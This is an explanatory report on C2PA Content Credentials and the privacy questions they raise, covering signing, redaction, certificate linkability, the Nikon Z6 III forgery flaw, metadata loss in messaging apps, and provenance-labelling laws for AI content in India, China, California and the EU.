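Content Credentials are records that a tool attaches to a file to describe where the file came from and how it has changed. Anyone can read and check them, whereas an account number in a watermark is useful only to the company that holds the key. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the current version, 2.4, covers pictures, video, audio, PDFs and Office documents, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed the body's conformance tests by May. Few pictures have a record so far. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running survey by a standards body for the news industry, had found one in 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026.

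### From a generated picture to a published one

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) builds each record from assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a statement about the file, such as that AI generated it. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim. If someone alters an assertion, it no longer matches its hash, and changing the list invalidates the signature. One assertion must be a "hard binding", a hash of the file's content, so the record won't match if someone attaches it to a different file.

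Suppose Asha makes her picture of the milking shed with an AI service that supports the standard. She crops the picture in an editor that also supports the standard, and a local news site publishes the cropped version.

1. The AI service writes an assertion that it created the picture with generative AI, and another containing the picture's hash. It lists both in a claim, along with its own name.
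2. The service signs the claim with its private key and adds a certificate containing the matching public key. It may also ask an outside authority for a time-stamp. It then embeds the whole record in the file.
3. When Asha opens the picture, the editor checks the record and notes the result. Cropping changes the picture, so the old hash no longer matches. The editor writes a second record with a new hash, an entry for the crop and a reference to the uncropped picture, which the standard calls an ingredient. It signs this record with its own key and keeps the first one beside it.
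4. The news site publishes the file unchanged. If its software resized the picture, it would have to add a third record, or the second would fail the check.
5. A reader's software compares the newest record with the picture and checks the signature. It then follows the certificate chain. An authority vouches for the editor's certificate, sometimes through another authority, until the chain reaches one on C2PA's Trust List.

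A record that passes the first checks is "valid", and it is also "trusted" if the chain reaches the list. Both words describe the record and its signer. C2PA stresses in its explainer that provenance alone cannot establish whether a picture is true.

The reader can't recheck the first record's hash, because the uncropped picture is gone, and has to rely on the editor's check. The history can also have gaps. If Asha crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard and then opens it in one that supports it, the second program's signature implicitly certifies the crop. If the first record has disappeared by then, the new one can begin with a picture of unknown origin, and could be valid and trusted without any mention of AI.

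Plain text can also carry a record, as a run of invisible characters. Asha's written warning could include one, but if anyone changed a word, the hash would no longer match the text.

### Identity, place and time

The standard requires much less about people than about tools:

| Information | Status |
|---|---|
| Hash of the content | Required |
| Whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one | Required |
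| Name of the software or device | Required |
| Signature and certificate | Required |
| A random identifier for the record | Required |
| Trusted time-stamp | Recommended |
| Location | Optional |
| Name of a person or organisation | Optional, through an extension |

Earlier versions of the C2PA standard could identify the people behind a file, but version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed identified humans from the core standard, and the signer is now the hardware or software. A separate extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets people prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in making the file. C2PA's *Security Considerations* allows such an identity to be pseudonymous or completely anonymous.

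The signer does not vouch for everything in the record. If Asha types in a photographer's name, the editor should list it among the "gathered" assertions, which come from someone other than the signer. The signature then shows that nobody has changed the name since, but not that it is correct.

Location is optional in the signed record, but it still needs care. Many cameras store GPS coordinates in a file's ordinary metadata, and C2PA recommends that tools copy such details into the signed record when the signer can vouch for them. Someone who deletes the coordinates from the ordinary metadata could therefore leave a copy in the record. C2PA also recommends that the content hash cover the ordinary metadata where possible. If it does, deleting the coordinates would cause the hash check to fail.

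The AI service's record doesn't name Asha, but it contains a unique random identifier. If the service logs which account received which record, it can trace the picture to her as reliably as it could with an account number in a watermark.

### What redaction removes and what it leaves

An editor can delete some assertions from an earlier record without breaking its signature, because the signature covers a hash of each assertion and not the assertion itself. C2PA calls this redaction. The editor has to list each deletion in a new record, including the type of information removed. A reader can see, for example, that a location was deleted, but not what it was. The old hash remains, so somebody might guess the deleted information and check the guess against the hash. The standard lets tools mix random data into an assertion, which would prevent such guessing as long as the random data is deleted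 too.

Tools aren't allowed to redact the content hash or the list of actions, so Asha can't use redaction to hide that AI made the picture or that she cropped it. The signing certificate also stays, because only assertions can be redacted.

Cropping a photograph can leave private details in its file. A record may include a thumbnail, and editing software normally keeps the earlier record when it adds a new one. If Asha crops a colleague out of a photograph, a thumbnail of the whole scene could remain in the file until someone redacts it.

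C2PA's explainer gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest. A human rights organisation checks the footage, redacts the details about the defender and passes it on for use in court. The redaction hides those details from the court and the public, but the organisation sees the full record first. The details also remain in any unredacted copy, including one on a phone that the police might seize.

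### What a certificate can reveal

An AI company can sign every customer's pictures with the same key, so its certificate only has to identify the company. A camera's certificate can disclose more, because if the camera uses one key for all its photographs, anyone can see that they came from the same camera. Suppose Asha posts holiday pictures under her own name, then anonymously sends a newspaper a photograph of the real shed taken with the same camera. The dairy could match the certificates and trace the photograph to her, even though neither record contains a name.

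Getting a certificate can also identify a photographer to the company that provides it. Users of Nikon's Z6 III camera request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and then load it onto the camera, so Nikon can know who requested one regardless of what their photographs disclose.

Google tried to avoid linking photos in this way on the Pixel 10, whose camera app adds Content Credentials to every photo. Lynch and Hanna (2025) promise that "no image or group of images can be related to one another" or to the person who created them. Photos signed with the same key could be linked, so to keep this promise a phone needs a new key and certificate for each photo.

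Fresh keys protect Asha from people who see her photographs, but not necessarily from the issuer of the certificates, which has to confirm that each request comes from a genuine phone. If the issuer recorded which phone received which certificate, it could link her photographs to one another. Google's promise therefore depends on what records the issuer keeps as well as on what the phone signs.

Time-stamps raise a similar problem. A tool normally gets one from an outside authority over the internet. The authority receives only a hash, but it could log the phone's internet address and the time. The Pixel 10 makes its own time-stamps without a connection. Google (2025) describes a trusted clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the clock the user can change. The phone synchronises the trusted clock while online, and the clock keeps running offline until the phone is switched off.

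Even with perfect certificates, a photograph can reveal its source in other ways. It may show Asha's reflection in a milk tank, and the faint noise pattern left by the camera's sensor can link it to other pictures taken with the same camera.

### Privacy guidance and its critics

C2PA's founding principles include privacy and human rights. *C2PA Harms Modelling* describes a process for finding possible abuses and adjusting the specification and its guidance to reduce them. But the *Security Considerations* document does not guarantee that personal information will remain confidential. The standard supports redaction and makes including an identity optional, and the companies that build the tools decide how to use these features.

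The same document describes a risk to readers. A record can refer to data on a remote server, and software that fetches the data reveals the reader's internet address to that server. The server's operator could then track who has looked at a picture. C2PA warns that this could put lives at risk in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain content. Someone could also frame a reader by hiding a reference to banned material inside a harmless picture. C2PA's main protection is that software doesn't have to retrieve remote data to validate a record.

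The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined the standard as a system for sharing "data and trust signals about media and its creators". Sharing data about creators raises privacy concerns that optional fields don't resolve. A time, a device model and a place might each be harmless alone, but together they could identify the one worker who was in the shed on Tuesday morning. The records are also standardised and machine-readable, so software can combine them across thousands of files.

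Leaving out a record may also count against a file. C2PA's explainer says the organization does not want a "two-tier media ecosystem" in which people trust files less because they have no record. But its deployment guidance advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid records "cautiously". By IPTC's figures, that advice would apply to more than 99% of pictures. It would also disadvantage someone who removed a record to protect a source.

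Other critics doubt that the records are reliable enough to justify any loss of privacy. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a longer technical study, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. In C2PA's own example of the human rights defender, courtroom evidence is one of the intended uses.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

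When Asha crops a signed photograph, the camera's signature no longer matches it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the editor can sign the new version, but readers then have to trust the editor. A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for this trust. If y is the published picture, the proof shows that somebody has an original picture x and a signature s for which two things are true:

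- s is a valid camera signature on x.
- Cropping x in the stated way produces exactly y.

A reader sees the type of edit, the proof and y, but not x. If Asha has cropped out a colleague, the reader can confirm, without seeing the colleague, that the rest of the picture came from the camera.

Creating such a proof takes far more work than checking it. *ZK-IMG* (2022) compares its own system with PhotoProof, an earlier one by Naveh and Tromer:

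| System | Size of picture | Time to create a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | 128 × 128 pixels | 306 seconds | 500 milliseconds |
| ZK-IMG, slowest edit | HD | 82 seconds | 8.1 milliseconds |

To create a proof, ZK-IMG needed up to 15.7 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has but most phones do not. Checking a proof takes the reader very little work, and for some edits it was faster than repeating the edit.

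VerITAS, which Datta and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to pictures with C2PA signatures and can prove edits such as cropping and resizing. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) says that VerITAS handles large images but needs considerable computing power and bandwidth. The paper proposes an alternative, a signature that remains valid when someone crops a JPEG. The signature is faster and smaller than a zero-knowledge proof, but it doesn't cover edits such as scaling or blurring.

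Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide part of the record instead of part of the picture. Ordinary redaction either keeps a location or deletes it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) instead demonstrates a proof that a camera took a picture within a given distance of a public landmark. Asha could prove that she took her photograph within two kilometres of the dairy's gate without disclosing the exact coordinates. The protection depends on the distance she chooses, since a circle containing only one building would hide very little. The system is a proof of concept, and the paper suggests extending it to other private data, such as biometric identifiers.

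All these proofs start from the camera's signature. If a camera signs something it didn't photograph, the proof will be correct and its conclusion will still be false.

### The flying pug and Nikon's certificates

That happened within days of Nikon introducing Content Credentials on the Z6 III in August 2025. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines several shots into one picture. Adam Horshack, a photographer and programmer, found that the camera would accept an image from another camera as one of the shots and sign the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the signed picture passed the public verification tool.

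Horshack later got the camera to sign a fully AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Unforgeability failed because the camera's software signed the picture without making sure it came from the lens, so the attack worked without breaking the signature or stealing a key.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. Nikon then emailed its registered users that it would revoke the certificates it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

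Revocation could not separate Horshack's pictures from honest ones, because they carried the same kind of certificate. Under C2PA's rules, the effect on an honest photographer's files depended on their time-stamps:

- A record without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the company revokes the certificate. An honest photograph would fail along with the pug.
- A record with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation date can remain valid. So can a forgery from the same period, unless the company sets the date early enough to exclude both.

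The photographs don't change. Their owners could use an editor to add a new record, but that record would show only that the editor had opened the file, not that a camera took the picture. The feature was about a week old when Horshack exposed the flaw, so few people had probably come to rely on it. The same decision would be much harder for a camera that newspapers had used for years.

heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept the forgeries. C2PA's rules allow this because, when a file contains no information about revocation, checking software that is online can look up the certificate's status but doesn't have to.

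Unlinkable certificates would make such a clean-up harder. If someone tampered with one Pixel phone, Google might want to revoke all of that phone's certificates and no others. But because each photograph has a fresh certificate, Google could identify them only if it had kept a record of which phone received which certificate, and keeping that record would weaken the privacy promise.

### Losing the record on the way

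Most records probably disappear without an attack. According to C2PA's guidance, taking a screenshot or exporting a file through the wrong program can remove them. Many websites also strip embedded data from every upload. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* lists Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp among the services that remove Content Credentials. LinkedIn keeps them and shows an icon that readers can click to see a summary. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that an OpenAI-generated picture lost its record when uploaded to ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's verification page recognised the original. C2PA's backup is a watermark or fingerprint that can lead back to a stored copy of the lost record.

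In messaging apps, the result depends on how Asha sends the picture. Several guides cover ordinary photo metadata, such as GPS coordinates. *How Photo Metadata Survives in WhatsApp, Telegram, and Signal* reports that a picture sent as a document arrives byte for byte identical to the original. TraceMute and *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?* both report that Signal strips the metadata and that Apple's iMessage keeps it.

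| How Asha sends the picture | What the app does | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, as a photo | Re-encodes it and drops most metadata | Lost |
| WhatsApp, as a document | Leaves the file unchanged | Kept |
| Signal, as a photo | Re-encodes it and strips metadata | Lost |
| iMessage | Keeps the original metadata | Probably kept |
| Telegram, as a photo | Compresses it, though the guides disagree about metadata | Probably lost |
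| Telegram, as a file | Leaves the file unchanged | Kept |

These guides come from software companies and bloggers, and they tested ordinary metadata, not Content Credentials. But the way the standard works supports the clearest rows. An unchanged file still contains its record. Re-encoding changes the data that the hash covers, so the record would fail the check even if the app copied it across. Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, but the guides' disagreement about the app is still a reason not to rely on any one of them.

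Asha benefits from losing the record, because Signal removes the location and any thumbnail of the uncropped scene when it re-encodes her photograph. But re-encoding also removes the statement that AI made the picture of the shed. To keep that statement while removing private details, an app would have to treat Content Credentials differently from other metadata and redact only those details.

The guides don't describe any Content Credentials label in WhatsApp or Signal chats. WhatsApp's "forwarded" label shows Dev that somebody passed the picture on, not where it came from. If the picture reached him as a document, he can upload it to a public verification site, but that shows it to someone outside the conversation. He could also check it with software on his own device. Unlike a watermark detector, a signature check needs no secret key, though the software still has to contact a server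 to find out whether a certificate has been revoked or to fetch a remote record.

A messaging app could do this check for him without weakening encryption, because it already has the decrypted file. It would have to deliver the original file, which is usually larger than the compressed version. Alternatively, Asha's app could check the record before compressing the picture and send Dev a label with the result. But Dev would then have to assume that her app sends the true result, the same assumption that undermined Kamakoti's originator tag.

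## Provenance rules for AI content in India, China, California and the European Union

When WhatsApp compresses a picture, it removes any signed record of where the picture came from. India, China and California now restrict the removal of marks of origin, and the law may soon apply to this practice. All three, along with the European Union, also require AI companies to add such marks. The four sets of rules took effect between September 2025 and August 2026.

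India, China and California require an AI company to include some kind of identifier in Asha's picture of the milking shed, though none of the four jurisdictions requires her name. The identifier can lead to her if the company records which account received it.

### India's identifier and the "computer resource"

India's rules on AI content amend the IT Rules, which also require messaging services to identify the first originator of a message under Rule 4(2). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the amendment on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February (Bar and Bench, 2026). The Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called the timeline "aggressive" in its *Summary Note* (2026). Six days after the amendment took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected some of its references to criminal law.

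The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning sound, pictures and video that software has created or altered so that people are likely to mistake them for a real person or event. It does not cover text, so Asha's written warning would need no mark. It also excludes routine editing such as colour correction, unless the result is misleading.

A service that helps people make or spread synthetic content has these duties, which the human rights group WITNESS sets out by rule number in WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026):

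- It must label the content prominently. A draft from October 2025 would have made the label cover 10% of the content, but MeitY dropped that requirement.
- It must embed permanent metadata or another technical record of provenance, including a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible".
- It must not allow anyone to remove, hide or alter the label or the metadata.

The identifier must point to "the computer resource of the intermediary", which here means the AI company's system and not Asha's phone. This wording leaves open whether every picture needs its own identifier. A single identifier for the whole service would work like a factory's stamp and reveal nothing about Asha, while a different one for each picture would work like a serial number, which the company could use to look up who received it.

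WITNESS calls this "platform traceability not content transparency". The identifier connects a picture to a company but doesn't record what the AI did to it. If a human rights organisation used AI to subtitle its footage, the footage could carry a permanent mark that doesn't distinguish subtitles from fabrication. That example is debatable because the rules exclude good-faith transcription and translation, but any edit outside the exclusions would raise the same problem.

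The rules also don't require a digital signature or a common technical standard. The ban on tampering makes forgery unlawful, but without a signature, a reader can't tell whether somebody has changed the metadata or copied it from another file.

WITNESS's main privacy objection to the Indian rules is that they don't limit the personal data in the metadata or prevent anyone from linking an identifier to a user. A government could compel a company to make that link. Content Credentials let an editor redact a name or location, but WITNESS sees no lawful basis under the rules for removing provenance data that identifies someone. The privacy risk depends partly on choices the rules leave to companies, since a service that used one identifier for all users, or kept no logs, couldn't link an identifier to a user.

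The government bases its case on harm that synthetic media has already caused. DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules* lists fabricated videos that influenced elections, fake recordings used in financial fraud and synthetic images that damaged people's reputations. These are good reasons for a visible label, which warns the viewer. They support a permanent identifier less directly, because most viewers have no use for one. It would mainly help investigators identify the service a fraudster used, and they would usually then want to know which customer it was.

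### Disclosing a user to a complainant

WITNESS reads another provision, Rule 3(1)(ca)(ii)(III), to mean that if a user breaks the synthetic-content rules, a platform may disclose the user's identity to a complainant who is a victim or is acting for one. The disclosure must be "in accordance with applicable law". The provision was not in the October 2025 draft, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

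Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video has a strong interest in learning who posted it, and may need a name to sue. But if Asha posts her picture of the shed on a social network, the dairy's owner could also complain as the victim of a realistic fake and ask who she is. WITNESS objects that the platform doesn't have to notify Asha first or let her contest the claim, and that the rule sets no clear standard for who counts as a victim. WITNESS wants any disclosure to require a court's authorisation and notice to the user.

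The safeguards are weaker than those in Rule 4(2), which requires an order from a court or an authorised official. That rule, though unpopular, did not provide for giving a user's name to a private complainant. The new provision applies only to users who have broken the rules, but the platform would have to decide whether they had.

### Indian rules and encrypted chats

It is unclear whether the Indian duties reach private encrypted messages. The general duties apply to a service whose system "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or spreading of synthetic content, and a messaging app helps people spread it. Large social media services, a class that includes large messaging services under the IT Rules, must also ask users to declare AI-generated content before it is "displayed, uploaded or published". Sending a picture to one friend is hardly publishing it, but it could count as uploading.

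If the duties apply, the WhatsApp app would have to carry them out before encrypting the message. It could ask Asha whether AI made her picture, read the file's metadata on her phone, and send Bilal a label inside the encrypted message. The company would not learn what she had sent.

Checking her answer is harder. The rules require large services to verify declarations with automated tools or other suitable measures, and WITNESS argues that current detectors make too many mistakes to base legal duties on. If a detector on Asha's phone only changed the label, the platform would learn nothing about the picture. A detector that reported suspicious pictures to the platform would reveal something about a private message that neither Asha nor Bilal had chosen to disclose.

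The ban on removing metadata could also cause problems for messaging apps, because compressing a photo might count as allowing the removal of a mark. An app could avoid this by copying the AI identifier into the compressed file and leaving out the other metadata.

Police with a copy of the shed picture could in principle use both parts of the IT Rules. The identifier would lead them to the AI company, which might have a record of the account that generated the picture. An order under Rule 4(2) would require WhatsApp to identify the account that first sent it. If a friend had made the picture for Asha, the two searches would identify different people.

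### China's hidden label

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. Four agencies issued them, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The measures define AI-generated content to include text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to the English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

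The measures distinguish explicit labels, which users can see or hear, from implicit labels hidden in a file's data. Article 5 requires the hidden label to include:

- information about the content's attributes, such as whether AI generated it
- the name or code of the service provider
- a reference number for the content.

The label must be in the file's metadata. The measures also encourage, but don't require, providers to add a watermark. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details, and separate guidelines explain how to construct the provider's code, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Chinese providers therefore have much more specific instructions than Indian ones.

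When users publish content, platforms must check its metadata for a hidden label. If the label shows that AI generated a picture, the platform adds a visible notice saying so. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the picture, the notice says that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, the notice says that the picture is suspected to be AI-generated.

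In all three cases, the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the file. If Asha publishes her picture on one platform and Bilal downloads it and publishes it on another, the file will list the AI service and both platforms, provided the second platform keeps the earlier entries. Each number could lead to an account if the company that wrote it had kept records linking the two. Unlike traceback, this would show a path of companies rather than accounts, and nobody would have to file a report to see it.

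The duties in Article 6 concern published content and do not mention private chats. Encryption is also less of an obstacle in China, where the dominant messaging app, WeChat, does not use end-to-end encryption.

### Six months of logs

A user may have a good reason not to want a visible label, for instance on a book illustration. Article 9 lets the provider leave it off if the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. The provider must then keep "relevant logs" for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the file must still carry the hidden label.

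The article doesn't define the logs. Since it makes the user responsible for the unlabelled picture, the logs would presumably have to show which user asked for it. If so, this is the most direct way to identify a person under any of the four marking requirements. The reference number in the file identifies the picture, and the provider must keep records about its production for six months. This duty doesn't apply when the user accepts the visible label, though the provider may keep logs for other reasons.

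Article 10 forbids anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label, or to provide tools for doing so. It therefore covers adding an AI label to a genuine photograph to discredit it, as well as removing a label from a fake. The word "maliciously" might protect someone who deletes a reference number for privacy, but the article contains no explicit exception for that.

In February 2026, Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the regulator, defended the system by saying that it made it possible to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). The hidden label identifies only a company, so investigators would need that company's records to identify a person. The regulator's description suggests that tracing is one of the system's purposes.

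### System data and personal data in California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) explicitly distinguishes information about a tool from information about its user. The 2024 version defined two kinds of provenance data. System provenance data described the type of device or service that produced the content, or concerned the content's authenticity, and was "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". Personal provenance data contained personal information, or unique details of a device or service that somebody could reasonably connect with a user.

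Each AI company had to offer a free public tool for checking whether its system had made a picture, video or recording. The tool had to show any system data it found and hide any personal data. If Dev checked the shed picture, he could learn which model made it, but not Asha's email address or her phone's serial number. A 2025 amendment exempted information inside a digital signature, so the tool might have been allowed to show a certificate unique to one camera.

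The legislature then rewrote this part of the law in SB 1000, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The bill took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The text published by CalMatters (2026) drops the term "personal provenance data" and the exception for signatures. It keeps the definition of system data, which the tool must still show, and bars the tool from outputting "personal information".

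The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the Act uses the definition of personal information in the state's consumer privacy law, which broadly covers information that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or household. A phone's serial number would probably still qualify. The tool may now display personal information if the person it concerns expressly agrees, so a photographer could choose to have their name shown. The company must first warn them that they can't withdraw the information from copies already in circulation.

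The amended Act applies to companies of any size, whereas the original covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Text is exempt, but every picture, video or recording that a system creates or substantially alters must, to the extent feasible, carry a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content.

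### The identifier that the law requires

The unique identifier could be either system data or personal data. Dev can't connect a random number with Asha, but the AI company can if it has logged which account received the picture, and the Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the number is system data, the tool must show it to Dev, and the dairy's lawyers could obtain it and ask a court to order the company to name the account. If it is personal data, the tool must hide it unless Asha has agreed.

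SB 1000 limits what a company can learn from the checking tool. The company may not collect or keep personal information from the person checking, or from the content they submit, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. It also may not demand unnecessary personal information as a condition of access. Google's public detector requires users to sign in. Google could defend this as a reasonable limit on access to prevent misuse, which the Act allows, but a user who wants to check a picture anonymously could argue that signing in is unnecessary.

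These limits on the tool don't stop the company from recording who generated each picture, or a court from ordering it to search those records. California thus protects Asha from members of the public who inspect her picture, but leaves the company's own ability to trace her largely unchanged.

Information about a tool can also reveal something about the person using it, even without identifying them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) describes a letter from Disability Rights California that raised this problem. People who can't speak because of conditions such as ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, may use an AI voice in everyday conversation. Marking that voice as AI-generated could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and disclose their disability.

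The legislature exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. After that, their output must carry a disclosure that the system is assistive technology. This answers the objection that listeners might mistake a person's own words for a fake, but it also reveals the speaker's disability more explicitly. Although the recording would not name the speaker, anyone who already knew them could learn of the disability from it.

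SB 1000 also excludes minor changes, such as cropping or brightening. If Asha took a real photograph of the shed and used AI only to brighten it, the law would not require a disclosure that the dairy could use to discredit her, though it would not forbid a company from adding one. The committee's analysis warns that someone could also pass a real picture through an AI system unchanged to give it a watermark and make it look fake.

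### Messaging platforms and cameras

Some of California's duties are still to come. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the dates through 2028, and SB 1000 adds the last one:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI companies must add hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | SB 1000 extends these duties to smaller companies |
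| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms must detect, show and preserve provenance data, and sites that host downloadable AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that add no disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must embed disclosures by default |
| 1 January 2029 | The exemption for assistive technology ends |

The 2027 rules may cover encrypted messaging. The Act counts a "mass messaging platform", one that lets people send content to more than 100 users at once, as a large online platform if it has more than two million monthly users. WhatsApp allows groups of more than 100 people. The definition begins with the words "public-facing social media platform", so a messaging company could argue that "public-facing" applies to every type of platform listed and excludes private chats. Neither the definition nor the platform duties mention encryption.

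GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final version of those duties, which the governor signed the same day as SB 1000. A platform must show whether the provenance data identifies a picture as AI-generated and let users inspect the system data. As far as technically feasible, it may not knowingly strip system data or digital signatures. These duties apply only to data that follows, or works with, a widely adopted standard. The platform does not have to keep or display personal information.

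A messaging app could meet these requirements without revealing anything about a private message to its operator. When Asha sends her picture, the app on her phone could read the picture's record, remove any personal details and keep the statement that AI made the picture. The app on Bilal's phone could then show him that statement. Preserving a valid signature would take more work, because the app would have to send the original file or add a new signed record to the compressed copy.

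The Act will require less disclosure for cameras than for AI systems. A camera's default record must include the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the date and time, but the Act does not require a unique identifier. A photograph of the real shed could therefore comply without a number that distinguished Asha's camera from others of the same model. A manufacturer could choose to use a certificate that identifies the individual camera.

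### Article 50 in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires less information than the other three laws. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that it is artificial. The mark need not include a company's name, a date or a unique identifier, so a provider could comply by using the same watermark for every customer, if that watermark was reliable enough.

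Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use from these duties, so Asha would not have to label a picture she sent privately to Bilal, though the AI company would already have had to mark it. Article 50 places no duty on a messaging service merely because it delivers the picture.

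These obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. On 10 June the Commission published a code with practical steps for meeting them (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, but Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

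While experts were drafting the code, WITNESS urged them to keep personally identifiable information out of provenance data by default and to leave control over it with rights-holders. Such a commitment in a voluntary code would bind only signatories, but Europe's general data protection law applies whether or not a company signs. The AI Act expressly preserves that law, along with the law on confidential communications. An account number in a watermark would normally be personal data for a company that could look up the customer. The company would need a legal basis for embedding it, and Article 50 doesn't obviously provide one, because a mark can show that content is artificial without identifying anyone.

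Europeans may receive AI content with more detailed marks than EU law requires. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by the Office of State Senator Josh Becker, includes a statement from the chairs of the working group on marking that describes the European and Californian rules as aligned. A company that sells the same image generator in both places could find it easiest to embed California's unique identifier everywhere, much as Anthropic applied its text watermark worldwide.

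### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Users can't sue under the Act. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) covered a press conference the day after the law took effect. It reported no enforcement action, and neither Meta nor Google answered its questions about compliance. SB 1000 then changed the law, and a case filed before 30 September can't continue if the new version permits the conduct.

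India relies on the threat that a platform could lose its legal immunity if it knowingly allows unlawful synthetic content or fails to act on it. The amendment also cut the time for obeying a lawful takedown order from 36 hours to three. WITNESS expects platforms to remove content first and review it later. They could take down genuine protest footage as easily as a fake, and a list of fines would not show those removals.

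China's measures leave penalties to existing laws and to the agencies responsible for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting. App stores also have to check the labelling materials of apps that offer generative AI, so a developer can face questions before its app reaches users. In the EU, a breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both introduced text watermarks in response to the European rules.

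### What each mark discloses about Asha

Her picture of the shed would carry different information under each law:

| | What the AI company must embed | Who can read it | Whether it leads to Asha |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the company's system | Depends on the format, since the rules set no common standard | Only through company records, though a platform may separately disclose a violator to a victim |
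| China | Content attributes, the provider's name or code, and a reference number | Platforms, which must check it, and others with software that reads the metadata | Through the provider's records, including logs it must keep for six months if she declines a visible label |
| California | Company, system and version, date and time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the picture | Anyone using the free tool, which must hide personal information unless she consents | Through the company's records, if it has linked the identifier to her account |
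| European Union | A machine-readable sign that the picture is artificial | Anyone with access to a suitable detector | Not from the required mark, unless the company adds an identifier |
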